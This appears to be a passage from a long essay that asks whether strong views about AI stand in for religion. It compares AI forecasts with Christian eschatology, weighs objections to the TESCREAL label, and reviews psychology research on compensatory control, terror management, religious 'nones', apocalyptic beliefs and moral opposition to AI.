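Torres and Epstein support the comparison with religion by matching forecasts about AI to Christian eschatology, the teaching on death, judgment, heaven and hell. Most of the matches in the table come from Torres, in Truthdig and an interview with Religion News Service, and the match with hell comes from Epstein. Each match leaves out a difference that would matter to a Christian.

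| Forecast or idea about AI | Christian counterpart | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity | The Rapture, when Christ takes believers up to heaven | The singularity would reach everyone, believers or not |
| AI catastrophe | The final judgment | A judge separates the righteous from the wicked, while the AI kills both |
| Uploading a mind to a computer | Eternal life | Christians traditionally expect to have bodies again, while an upload leaves the body behind |
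| Cryonics, or freezing the dead | Resurrection | Revival depends on a company's freezers and on later inventions |
| Settling space | Heaven | People or machines would have to build it |
| AGI | God, or a demon | Engineers would make it |
| Roko's Basilisk | Hell | It punishes people for not helping to build it, not for their sins |

Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment from LessWrong, the rationalists' web forum. In it, a future superintelligence that wants to do good would want to exist as early as possible. It might therefore torture anyone who had heard of it and not helped to build it, so that people today have a reason to help. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the forum and said it had caused some readers psychological damage.

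Epstein compares the Basilisk to Way of the Future as an attempt to organize a community of belief, and considers the Basilisk the larger and more influential of the two. That seems too strong. The story frightened some readers, but a thought experiment can frighten people who don't believe its conclusion, and the founder of the forum where it appeared banned the idea instead of trying to spread it.

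### From resemblance to religion

The argument from these parallels has four steps:

1. Christian eschatology includes a break in history, a judgment, a victory over death and a paradise.
2. Prominent forecasts about AI have counterparts to these.
3. Beliefs that have such counterparts are a religion in structure.
4. Therefore prominent forecasts about AI are a religion in structure.

The second step is true of some forecasts, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which has nearly all the counterparts. But a doomer who expects everyone to die, and has no interest in uploading or in other galaxies, predicts a catastrophe but no paradise, and someone who expects AI to raise economic growth by a few percentage points predicts neither.

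The third step is the weak one, because "a religion in structure" is ambiguous. If it means only that the beliefs have a plot similar to a religion's, the conclusion repeats the second step. If it means that the beliefs really are a religion, the argument needs a definition of religion. A substantive definition, which requires belief in something supernatural, won't help, since the AI in these forecasts is a product of engineering. A functional definition, based on what beliefs do for the people who hold them, might help, but it would require evidence about people's lives, and the parallels all come from texts.

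A belief about AI can follow the plot of an apocalyptic prophecy without being religious. An account published by the Social Science Research Council lists stages of such prophecies, including a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, and an intervention that saves it. Its secular example of an intervention is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers discovered a real asteroid heading for Earth, their accurate warnings would follow the same stages.

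People who talk about the future may also inherit religious ideas without the religion. An interview in FARSIGHT, a magazine for futurists, calls this "epistemic osmosis", in which people who speculate about personhood and purpose draw on ideas that are hundreds or thousands of years old. Similarly, English speakers say "goodbye", which began as "God be with ye", without meaning it as a prayer. Osmosis would explain the parallels in the table quite well without assuming a religious void or a faith.

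Anyone who looks for religious features in a movement will find some. Christians have long divided their religion into creed, worship and code of conduct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every collective movement has something of each. It is fairer to choose the list of features before examining the movement. On the five-feature list, the rationalists and effective altruists of the San Francisco Bay Area have ethical norms, expect benefits from taking part and form a distinct community. They have little that anyone would call worship, and the AI they expect isn't superempirical. Three of the five features make them a borderline religion, and a vegan society gets the same score. If belief in something superempirical is required, neither group qualifies as a religion.

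Some scholars would reject this attempt to separate religious beliefs from secular ones. Another essay in The Immanent Frame, which calls the singularity a fantasy about a "messianic robot God", argues that the line between secular and sacred depends on time and place and that people constantly redraw it. That is probably right, but the less stable the line is, the less we learn from calling AI movements religious.

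### Brennan's objection

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects that the label TESCREAL groups people with opposed forecasts, such as Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Brennan also complains that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without wanting to become a digital mind.

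Brennan concedes, though, that Yudkowsky and Andreessen have a good deal in common. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing, but a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that both parties believe in voting and free speech. Two years later, Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, which is hard to reconcile with a very strange future. If the later description is right, the two men share less than Brennan first allowed, and the objection gets stronger.

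In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres answers that the movements are distinct but close. Torres imagines a six-foot-wide map of ideologies on which the seven occupy different places when seen up close but merge when seen from across the room. Torres attributes the quarrels between them to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar people to fight over details. As an example, Torres compares Yudkowsky with the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. Both eventually want superintelligence and want it to spread through the universe. The only significant difference Torres finds is over whether it must share human values.

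Yudkowsky thinks that one difference decides whether everyone dies, so it is strange to call it small. How close these people's views are also depends on the question. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants a halt too, so on what governments should do next year, he and Torres would be closer to each other than to Verdon. Torres also chose Verdon as the example and did not address Brennan's, which was Andreessen.

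The camps could belong to one religion even though their forecasts are opposed. Christians have disagreed for centuries about who goes to hell and whether anyone stays there. Epstein describes the camps as "sects or denominations", and Brennan jokes that Lutherans hate other kinds of Lutherans most. Brennan's objection is stronger against using the label to predict what a particular person thinks than against the claim that the camps have a common ancestry.

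Torres has since narrowed the label. In 2023 they defined a TESCREAList as anyone with links to more than one of the seven movements. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, objects that sharing members is no reason to group movements under one name. Torres now requires a person to hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that humanity ought to create one or more new posthuman species. This definition is better because it excludes Brennan's effective altruist. But it also makes Torres's claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist harder to support, because the claim now depends on what all these people want. A commenter under Torres's post guessed that 5% to 10% of the area's adults were transhumanists, but neither Torres nor the commenter cites a survey.

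Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world makes a community religious. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933.

### Lazar's objection

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands of AI's history that don't fit its story. He said the idea had received little serious discussion because Torres and Gebru attack people on social media who disagree with them. Torres replied that the idea is fairly new, that its use is growing, and that whether it is polemical is a matter of opinion. Torres added that there is good reason to be upset about a movement they consider dangerous and often racist.

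In the later post, Torres says that calling the acronym a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", since they and Gebru coined it for people they see as deeply problematic. The historical part of Lazar's objection matters more, because a hostile label can still be accurate. The field of AI had its name by 1956, a year before the biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism", and researchers spent decades on chess and translation without needing any of the seven ideologies.

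Torres can reply that they are explaining the race to build superintelligence, not the whole field, and they challenge Lazar to tell the story of that race without mentioning all seven ideologies. Some of the links are strong. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But even if the story has to include all seven, it may also have to include much else, such as cheap computing power and rivalry between companies. It would also mainly explain the people who founded and funded the laboratories, and most people with strong views about AI have never heard of extropianism.

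## Whether people without religion need something in its place

A story about AI can fill a religious gap only in someone who has one. The substitution hypothesis is the claim that people who lack religion meet the same needs through some other belief or cause. It has three parts:

1. People need their lives to have meaning, or need the world to have some order.
2. Religion meets this need.
3. When religion is absent, the need remains and another belief takes over the job.

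A person can accept the first two parts and reject the third. Someone who stops going to church may have less meaning in her life afterwards, much as someone who loses a close friend may never find another. Or she may get enough meaning from her family and work without adopting any new belief.

The need may also vary greatly between people. The psychologist Clay Routledge, who helped develop a measure of the need for meaning, told the John Templeton Foundation that some people think about meaning all the time and that others "just honestly don't care for the most part". He also found that people with a strong need for meaning were much more likely to be religious. This counts against the substitution hypothesis, because it suggests that people without religion need meaning less, on average, than believers. The hypothesis would then apply mainly to people who have a strong need for meaning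 and can't believe in God. That is still consistent with Krier's claim, since he wrote only about some people.

### Compensatory control

Psychologists have mostly tested these ideas by threatening something that people value and then measuring whether they believe something else more strongly. One theory behind these experiments is compensatory control, which Aaron Kay and colleagues applied to religion in 2008. According to this theory, people want to feel that they control their lives, and they dislike thinking that events are random. When they lose that feeling of control, they first try to get it back through their own actions. If they can't, they put more faith in an outside power that seems to be in charge, such as God or a government. For example, a mother who can do nothing more for her sick son might pray for him.

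In Kay's experiment, participants recalled a recent pleasant event that they had controlled either completely or not at all. They then rated how plausible it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls what happens in the universe. Those who recalled an event they hadn't controlled gave higher ratings. The difference disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead of a controller, so participants seemed to want someone in charge, not just any comforting belief. By September 2018, other works had cited the paper about 600 times, but the original result came from roughly nine people in each group.

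Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Kay was a co-author. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, the Dutch participants who recalled a lack of control averaged 2.55 and those who recalled having control averaged 2.76, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The Dutch data were about five times as probable, and the American data about eleven times as probable, if the memory task had no effect than if it raised belief in a controlling God.

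The task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives. They followed the instructions, and those asked to recall an uncontrollable event rated it as uncontrollable. But the events were things like a neighbor quietly paying for dinner, which would lead few people to turn to God. A war or a serious illness might still do so. The replication therefore removes the best-known evidence for the theory without showing that the theory is wrong. In seven other experiments, van Elk and Lodder also found no evidence that such tasks change people's sense of control.

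One result did hold up. Americans who felt less in control of their lives tended to believe more in a controlling God, although the correlation was weak (−0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1). The causation could also run the other way, because someone who thinks God plans everything will report having less control. The Dutch participants showed no such correlation. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that people in the Netherlands may get their sense of order from the government or from science. The substitution hypothesis predicts this, but the researchers didn't measure faith in either one. Without those measurements, a defender of the theory can answer any negative result by naming another possible substitute.

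Some broader evidence suggests that people look for order when they lack control. A 2015 meta-analysis of 55 studies found an average correlation of 0.24, which van Elk and Lodder reduced to about 0.19 after correcting for missing studies. However, the "order" in this research is often very modest, such as a theory that divides Alzheimer's disease into stages or a consumer product with a clear visual border. If a product with a border helps someone feel that the world is orderly, the need for order can't explain why they would want a story about the fate of humanity.

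### Terror management

Terror management theory holds that knowing they will die distresses people, so they commit themselves to a culture whose values give life a purpose beyond survival. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that culture more strongly. A religion that promises an afterlife is an obvious source of reassurance, but a nation can also provide it because it outlasts its citizens.

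In a well-known 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans to imagine either their own death or watching television. Those who imagined their death expressed more pro-American views. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues tried to repeat this in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. Some laboratories used a procedure approved by experts in this field, and others designed their own. Across all 21, participants reminded of death supported their own worldview more by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Earlier published studies had found an average effect of about 0.8.

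Chatard and colleagues objected that the project had departed from its published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 participants per condition at each laboratory. They found a significant effect when they kept only the laboratories that met this standard. Other rules were also defensible, such as counting only white participants born in the United States, for whom the original researchers most expected the effect. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues therefore analyzed all 45 distinct samples that the rules produced. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect, so Chatard's result depends heavily on the choice of rule. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed attempts to make people more patriotic by reminding them of death, one with 101 Norwegians and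 one with 784 Americans.

An earlier step in the theory has better support. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin" or "coffee". People who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the word task straight away. The substitution hypothesis also requires these thoughts of death to make people hold on to a worldview, and that effect did not replicate in *Many Labs 4*.

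### Belief in science and progress

If a secular belief can serve the same purpose as a religious one, nonreligious people should hold it more firmly when they feel threatened. In *Scientific faith*, Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013) tested this with belief in science, which they defined as more than trust in scientists. Their ten-item scale included the statement that all the tasks human beings face are "soluble by science", which is close to Andreessen's claim that technology can solve any material problem.

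They first gave the scale to 100 competitive rowers, who were not very religious. About half completed it in the hour before a race and the rest at a training session. The rowers about to race were more stressed and scored higher on belief in science, averaging 4.03 out of 6 against 3.54. But the researchers did not assign rowers to the two groups at random, and those about to race might have been thinking about the science behind their training.

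The second experiment did randomly assign people, asking 60 staff and students at two British universities to write about either their own death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death scored higher on belief in science (3.94 versus 3.41), but were no different in how religious they said they were. These results fit the idea that a threat strengthens whatever people already believe, but the sample was small, and the same kind of method later failed in much larger studies of patriotism.

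The Dutch psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues reported similar findings for progress and evolution. In their studies, people with a reduced sense of control were more attracted to an account of evolution as an orderly, predictable process, and belief in human progress also seemed to compensate for a lack of control. They reported that the threat lowered people's sense of control, but Hoogeveen's larger replication failed to lower it with a similar method. The positive results are hard to weigh until someone repeats them with large samples.

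Even if all these findings are right, the experiments don't quite test whether people replace religion with something else. Nobody in them lost a religion or took up a cause. A few minutes after a mild threat, participants reported slightly stronger belief in something many of them already believed. Farias and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether believing in science makes anyone less anxious.

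These theories fit accelerationists more easily than doomers. A person who fears death or disorder may well take comfort in the thought that AI will cure diseases and make everyone rich. The thought that AI will kill everyone is less comforting, and a machine that nobody can switch off is a severe threat to a person's sense of control. A supporter of compensatory control theory could reply that frightening stories can still make the world seem orderly. Some studies have found that people who feel they lack control are more likely to believe in conspiracies, perhaps because a plot is easier to understand than bad luck. But the theory then predicts both comforting and terrifying beliefs, and its supporters need a way to predict who will hold which.

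### The search for meaning

A need for meaning can explain why doomers believe what they do, even if the belief doesn't comfort them. A soldier may be terrified and still have a clear sense of purpose. On this account, religious people find meaning in believing that they are part of a cosmic drama and that somebody intended them to be in it. People who reject religion lose this source of meaning and look for another, preferring one that doesn't require belief in the supernatural.

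*We are not alone* (Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance, 2017) applied this account to belief in intelligent aliens. Their existence would mean that humans aren't alone in the universe, and in some stories they watch over us with technology far beyond our own. The stories use scientific language, which may appeal to someone who no longer believes in angels. The writer Michael Shermer has called these aliens "secular gods". The researchers did not ask about AI, but these aliens are similar enough to superintelligence to make this the nearest published test of Krier's idea.

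In their first study, 274 American undergraduates read either an essay arguing that human life is meaningless and insignificant in the universe or one about the limitations of computers. The students then rated three statements on a nine-point scale: that intelligent life exists on other planets, that UFOs are real, and that the government is hiding information about aliens. Those who had read that life is meaningless averaged 4.71, and the others 3.96.

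The second study compared 463 Christian students with 74 atheists and agnostics. The nonreligious students averaged 5.80 on the same questions, and the Christians averaged 4.74. In two further studies, Routledge and colleagues found that less religious people tended to report less meaning in their lives, those who reported less meaning tended to search for it more, and those who searched more tended to believe more in aliens.

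Each result has other possible explanations. An essay about how small humanity is may make readers think about the size of the universe, and therefore about who else might live there. Christians may doubt that aliens exist because their religion teaches that God gave humans a special place. In that case, Christianity lowers belief in aliens, and the stronger belief among non-Christians isn't filling a void. The chain of associations comes from questionnaires, which can't establish that the lack of meaning came first. The effects are also modest. Differences in religiosity accounted for about 7% of the variation in belief about aliens in the second study, and even the students who had just read that life is meaningless scored slightly below the middle of the scale.

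A much larger survey gives a rough comparison. *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) reports that 95% of 6,114 adults in 112 countries thought intelligent aliens probably or definitely exist. Of nine possible predictors of how firmly people believed this, the strongest was how often they came across material about UFOs (standardized coefficient 0.213). People who thought humans were special believed less firmly (−0.162), which fits the explanation based on Christian teaching. Curious people believed more firmly (0.109), and people who trusted institutions believed less firmly (−0.107).

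Anxiety about the unknown in the universe had a coefficient of only 0.038, which means that a person one standard deviation more anxious than another would score about 0.02 points higher on a five-point scale. All the predictors together explained 13.6% of the variation.

This counts against the idea that existential anxiety drives belief in aliens, but it is weaker evidence against Routledge's account. Eldadi and colleagues didn't measure religiosity or the search for meaning. They also recruited participants through social media, and 95% of the sample agreed, which left little variation to explain. They asked whether aliens exist anywhere, while Routledge also asked about UFOs and government secrets. In one survey, 58% of astrobiologists thought intelligent aliens were likely to exist, so many people may simply find the scientific case persuasive. People who think AI is dangerous could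 likewise simply find the arguments for that view persuasive.

### Whether nones report a void

Nones are people who describe themselves as atheist, agnostic or nothing in particular. They are the obvious people to ask whether losing religion leaves a void, but many of them still hold religious beliefs. Pew Research Center's *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) covers 22 countries and more than 10,000 nones. In the United States, 45% of nones said they believed in God, and in Brazil 92% did. The share who thought there was probably or definitely life after death ranged from 19% in Hungary to 65% in Peru.

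People also leave religion for reasons that have little to do with belief. Among American nones, 47% said that disliking religious organizations was an extremely or very important reason for being nonreligious, while 32% said the same of not believing in God or a higher power. Someone who leaves because she dislikes her church may still believe in God, in which case she has no lost belief to replace.

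Religiously unaffiliated people who reject God, an afterlife and anything spiritual beyond the natural world are a better group for testing the hypothesis. Pew found that they make up 28% of all adults in Sweden, 8% in the United States and 2% in Mexico. If every such person needed a replacement for religion, a far larger share of people in Sweden than in Mexico should have consuming secular causes, after allowing for differences in wealth, education and politics, but Pew did not look for this difference.

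Spiritual beliefs among nones look more like beliefs that remain after a person stops identifying with a church than like a replacement for religion. Pew Research Center's *What do religious 'nones' believe?* (2025) reports that in most of the 22 countries studied, at least half of nones think animals have spirits or spiritual energies. But nones are generally less likely than religious people in the same country to hold spiritual beliefs of this kind. If these beliefs were replacing religion, they should be more common among people who had left it.

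Most nones don't seem to miss religion itself. In half of the countries, at least 60% said religion was not at all important in their lives. People who say this may still feel that their lives lack purpose, but Pew Research Center didn't report on people's sense of purpose in either study. The figures are therefore evidence against a widespread longing for religion, but they don't show whether people feel a gap that they don't connect to religion.

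In the Nones Project, a survey of more than 12,000 nonreligious Americans, the political scientist Ryan Burge and the theologian Tony Jones sort these "nones" into four groups: nones in name only, the spiritual but not religious, "dones" and zealous atheists. The dones, about a third of the nones, have little interest in either religion or spirituality. The zealous atheists, who try to talk others out of religion, are only about a tenth. These proportions make it hard to argue that people without religion usually look for another faith to preach, although they don't show who feels a void, and a done could be passionate about politics.

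### Automation and religious decline

Krier's claim implies that a lack of religion leads to interest in AI. The psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues argued in 2023 that technology also leads to the loss of religion. They compared 68 countries and territories over about 15 years, using the number of industrial robots as a measure of exposure to automation. Religiosity fell faster where there were more robots, even after they allowed for wealth, population and access to electricity and telephones. They found similar links among American metropolitan areas and among individuals followed for years.

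Their explanation is that people turn to religion partly to solve problems, and pray more during wars and natural disasters. Automation gives them another way to solve some problems, so they pray and attend services less. Other people then see fewer signs of sincere faith around them and become less likely to believe. For example, a farmer with reliable irrigation has less reason to pray for rain, and his children grow up without seeing him do it.

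The evidence is mainly correlational, with large exceptions. Thailand has many robots and is one of the most religious countries in the data, while Vietnam has far fewer robots and is much less religious. Jackson and colleagues present automation as one of several causes of religious decline. Their experiment helps establish which way the causation runs, but reading about technology for a few minutes is very different from living with it for decades.

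Jackson's account is about practical help, which irrigation can give a farmer without giving him a sense of purpose. Both accounts could therefore be true of the same person, if technology first made prayer seem unnecessary and a story about technology later gave him the purpose his church used to provide. But Jackson's findings make simple comparisons unreliable. If a survey showed that AI enthusiasts are less religious, they might be filling a void, or working with machines might have made them less religious. Researchers would need to know which change came first.

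### Hoffer's interchangeable movements

Krier's claim that people with strong views on AI would otherwise fix on something else resembles a famous argument by Eric Hoffer, a self-educated longshoreman in San Francisco. In *The True Believer* (1951), Hoffer argued that mass movements attract the same sort of person whatever they teach. People who are ready to join one are usually "ripe for any effective movement", so religious, nationalist and revolutionary movements compete for the same recruits.

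Hoffer thought that these recruits were frustrated people who wanted to escape from themselves. A man who considers his own life spoiled can stop thinking about it by giving himself to a cause. He needs certainty, companions and a glorious future, and many causes offer all three. Hoffer noted that in Germany before Hitler took power, it was often a matter of chance whether a restless young man became a Communist or a Nazi. He also noted that Jewish families in tsarist Russia could have one son in the revolutionary movement and another in the Zionist one.

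Hoffer's theory explains why a person might go from one all-embracing cause to another that contradicts it. If he was right, a fanatical doomer would convert to accelerationism more easily than to indifference. But he relied on striking examples, and he didn't count the frustrated people who joined nothing or the Communists who would never have considered becoming Nazis. Two brothers who join different movements may show that their family was in a desperate situation, not that either would have been happy in the other's movement.

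Hoffer's theory also differs from the substitution hypothesis. He thought the void comes from a person's disappointment with himself, which religious people can feel too. He also counted religious movements among the mass movements he considered interchangeable. On his view, a devout churchgoer who hates his life is a more likely recruit than a contented atheist. So even if lack of religion has nothing to do with it, Krier could be right that some people would have found another cause.

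### Testing the "something else" claim

Krier's third claim is the counterfactual that if AI had never become a subject of serious argument, a person with strong views about it would now have another totalizing narrative that did for her what AI does. "Something else" has to mean a totalizing narrative, because almost everyone who spends evenings reading about AI would otherwise have spent them on something. If gardening counted, the claim would be true of nearly everybody and not very informative.

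The claim is also about particular people. Without AI, just as many people might have consuming causes, but they might be different people. For example, an engineer who now thinks only about AI might have had no such cause, while his neighbor might have taken up a campaign that AI has pushed out of the news. Researchers couldn't detect this by counting people with consuming causes across the whole population, but they could look for three kinds of evidence about people like the engineer.

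One test is whether people consumed by AI were once consumed by another cause. If, say, 60% of them had been, compared with 20% of people who know just as much about AI and take it calmly, that would support Krier. The comparison group is essential because many people have a passionate cause at nineteen and lose interest by thirty. Researchers should look for earlier causes in old posts or membership records where they can, since people tend to remember their past in a way that suits their present views.

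Researchers could also look at how one cause replaces another. If a woman left her church in 2019, felt aimless for three years and then became absorbed in AI, her history fits substitution. It does not fit if she was content in between, or if she left the church because she already found AI more convincing. What people do after they lose interest in AI is just as informative. Someone who quickly becomes equally devoted to an unrelated cause, such as animal rights, resembles the recruits to mass movements that Hoffer described. A doomer who becomes an accelerationist is weaker evidence, since new research on controlling AI could persuade a reasonable person to make the same change.

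The third kind of evidence is whether a person's commitments rise and fall together. Researchers could ask the same people every year how much purpose they get from religion, politics, AI, work and family. If AI is a substitute for religion, it should give someone more purpose as religion gives her less, and religion or politics should recover if her interest in AI fades. If all her commitments grow and shrink at the same time, she may just be going through an energetic or a gloomy period. Measuring only the hours she spends on each would be misleading, because free time is limited and more time on AI leaves less for church, even if church gives her as much purpose as before.

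The best test would involve people who lose a source of purpose for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Churches sometimes close because the roof is failing or the diocese has run out of money. Researchers could follow members of these churches and of similar churches that stayed open. If the people whose churches closed were later more likely to take up a consuming cause, whether AI or anything else, that would be good evidence that some people need something in religion's place.

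## What is known about people with strong views on AI

If Krier is right, an ordinary survey should find that people who have made AI the center of their lives lacked purpose beforehand more often than people who know about as much about AI but take it calmly.

Krier's claim covers people on both sides, so the pattern is easy to miss. Suppose 30% of doomers, 30% of accelerationists and 10% of everyone in between used to feel that their lives lacked purpose. Krier would be right, but a researcher who only asked whether people who had felt this way like AI more or less than others do might find no difference, because the doomers' dislike of AI would offset the accelerationists' enthusiasm.

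A good test of Krier's claim would measure people's sense of purpose, their religion, what they know about AI, what they think of it and how much of their life it takes up. No published study appears to have done this. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano came fairly close when they surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, but seem to have left out religion and purpose. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that lonelier and more neurotic people in the survey had gloomier views of what AI would do to society, while people with higher self-esteem and better social skills were more hopeful.

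These results fit at most half of Krier's claim. Loneliness is a kind of void, but it was associated only with pessimism about AI, and on Krier's account we would expect voids among people with strong views on either side. Neurotic people also tend to worry about most things, so their worry about AI needs no special explanation. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", which suggests that few of them had made AI central to their lives.

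### Expecting the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of beliefs about the end of the world in general, *End of world beliefs are common*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. After registering their hypothesis and analysis plan, they gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

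Matthew Billet, the psychologist who led the work, said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people mean different things by the end of the world. Some mean human extinction, and others mean a collapse or transformation of civilization that may lead to a utopia. Both camps in the AI debate could therefore answer the questionnaire. The table shows its five dimensions and the answers a typical member of each camp might give.

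| Dimension | Question | Doomer | Accelerationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | Perhaps within years | Perhaps within years |
| Human cause | Will people bring it about? | Yes, by building AI | Yes, by building AI |
| Divine cause | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? | No | No |
| Personal control | Can I influence it? | A little, by campaigning | A little, by building |
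| Emotional value | Will it be good or bad? | Bad | Good |

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of people in the survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI and disinformation). If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 280 people answered about technology, and few of them can have been committed doomers or accelerationists.

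*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end of the world was near rated the risk they were assigned as more severe. They were also more willing to support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government and social order. People who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risks as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained after controls for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

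Beliefs about the end of the world are associated with attitudes to particular dangers, including AI. This link doesn't have to come from an unmet need, because someone who thinks a disaster is close has an obvious reason to want costly measures against it, even if their life already has a purpose.

The comparison between religious and nonreligious people is more relevant to Krier's claim. Petrova reports that nonreligious participants thought the end of the world was farther off than the religious groups did, and that they didn't expect it to be good. If losing religion generally left a void that people filled with stories about the end of the world, nonreligious people should have been at least as likely as believers to think the end was near.

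Age makes this result a little stronger. Belief in a near end generally declined with age, although UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* notes that it held steady or rose among evangelicals and Muslims. Nonreligious Americans are younger than average, so if that was also true in this sample, their age should have made them expect the end sooner, but they expected it later.

A defender of Krier could reasonably reply that several religions teach that the world will end, so believers, unlike nonreligious people, have a religious source for the idea. There could also be a small group of nonreligious people who feel a void and find AI doom gripping, but who don't show up in the averages. To find that group, researchers would have to compare nonreligious people who have a strong sense of purpose with those who don't. The published accounts of the study don't mention this comparison.

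Billet does think these beliefs can help people cope with an uncertain world. He told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe they have a personal role in the end of the world and that a utopia will follow. This describes some accelerationists fairly well, but fewer doomers, who may believe they have a role but expect nothing good to follow if they fail.

### Moral objections to AI

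Researchers have studied opponents of AI more directly. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues argue that moral objections are part of why some people refuse AI even when it would help them. They first analyzed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headlines presented AI as a moral issue about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified food. Editors choose headlines, so this is better evidence about public argument than about what opponents privately think.

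The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, which means they would keep their view even if the harms they cite were absent or the benefits were real. They also tended to think that a little of the practice is as wrong as a lot, and that it is wrong whatever the local customs. Someone who objects to AI-generated art in this way would object to a single picture in a country where nobody minded, even if no artist lost a commission.

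In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses covered: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI. Moral opponents are a minority of the public. If 60% of opponents disregarded risks and benefits, that group would make up about 4% of the whole sample for the use with the least opposition and 26% for the use with the most. Inzlicht also calls them a minority "despite how loud they are" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

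People's moral attitudes to the different uses were also correlated strongly enough that a single underlying factor explained them best. Someone who morally objected to AI-generated art, for example, would tend to object to legal AI too, although the two have different risks. The researchers take this as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI, but it could also come from a shared reason. Someone who believes AI companies built their systems with stolen writing and pictures can object to every product those companies sell on that ground, and would get the same score as someone with only a gut feeling.

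The researchers also found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms, such as risks and errors. People often have both moral and practical reasons for the same view, and mention the practical ones because they expect a stranger to accept them, so the practical reasons are not necessarily excuses. It is also hard for people who are convinced that AI is harmful to answer a question that asks them to suppose it isn't. Some respondents may have said their view wouldn't change because they never really accepted the supposition.

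The follow-up is stronger evidence because it recorded what people did. The researchers contacted participants from two of their surveys again, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a task in which using AI would help. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less. These people were evidently willing to give up useful help because of their view, and at least some of them had held it for more than a year and a half.

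Inzlicht says in the announcement of a talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), that moralization "makes a person ignore evidence" and treat an empirical question as settled. The surveys don't quite establish that. A shopper who refuses to buy shirts made with forced labor may know exactly how cheap and well made they are. Her objection isn't about price or quality, so she hasn't ignored that evidence. Oldemburgo de Mello grants in her essay that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how moralization works.

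Someone can hold a firm moral objection without looking to it for purpose. Consequence insensitivity is about what would change a person's mind, whereas Krier's claim is about the role the view plays in their life. A shopper who objects to forced labor may think about it only twice a year, when she needs a shirt. Similarly, an opponent of AI companions might refuse ever to use one but otherwise not think about them.

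Strong views on AI can also fill a void without being insensitive to consequences. A safety researcher might work on AI every day, make all her friends through it and feel for the first time that her life matters, yet be ready to stop if someone proved the danger wasn't real. She would fit Krier's claim, but the survey would not find her insensitive to consequences. Moral conviction can give some people a purpose, as it did for many abolitionists, but the reported results don't measure purpose, so they can't show how often this happens with AI.

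### Religion and attitudes to AI

The research mostly suggests that religious people are more afraid of AI than nonreligious people are. One might expect the opposite if nonreligious people turned to belief in AI doom because they lacked a religion. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys, one of a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and one of 411 religious Americans. The more religious Chileans were more anxious about AI, and the more religious Americans were more likely to see it as a threat.

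The American survey also covered three possible reasons for this: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, and an aversion to "playing God". The researchers suggest that social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may help explain the link. A devout person might feel that engineers should not make something that resembles a mind. Because this worry comes from the person's religion, it does not fill a religious void.

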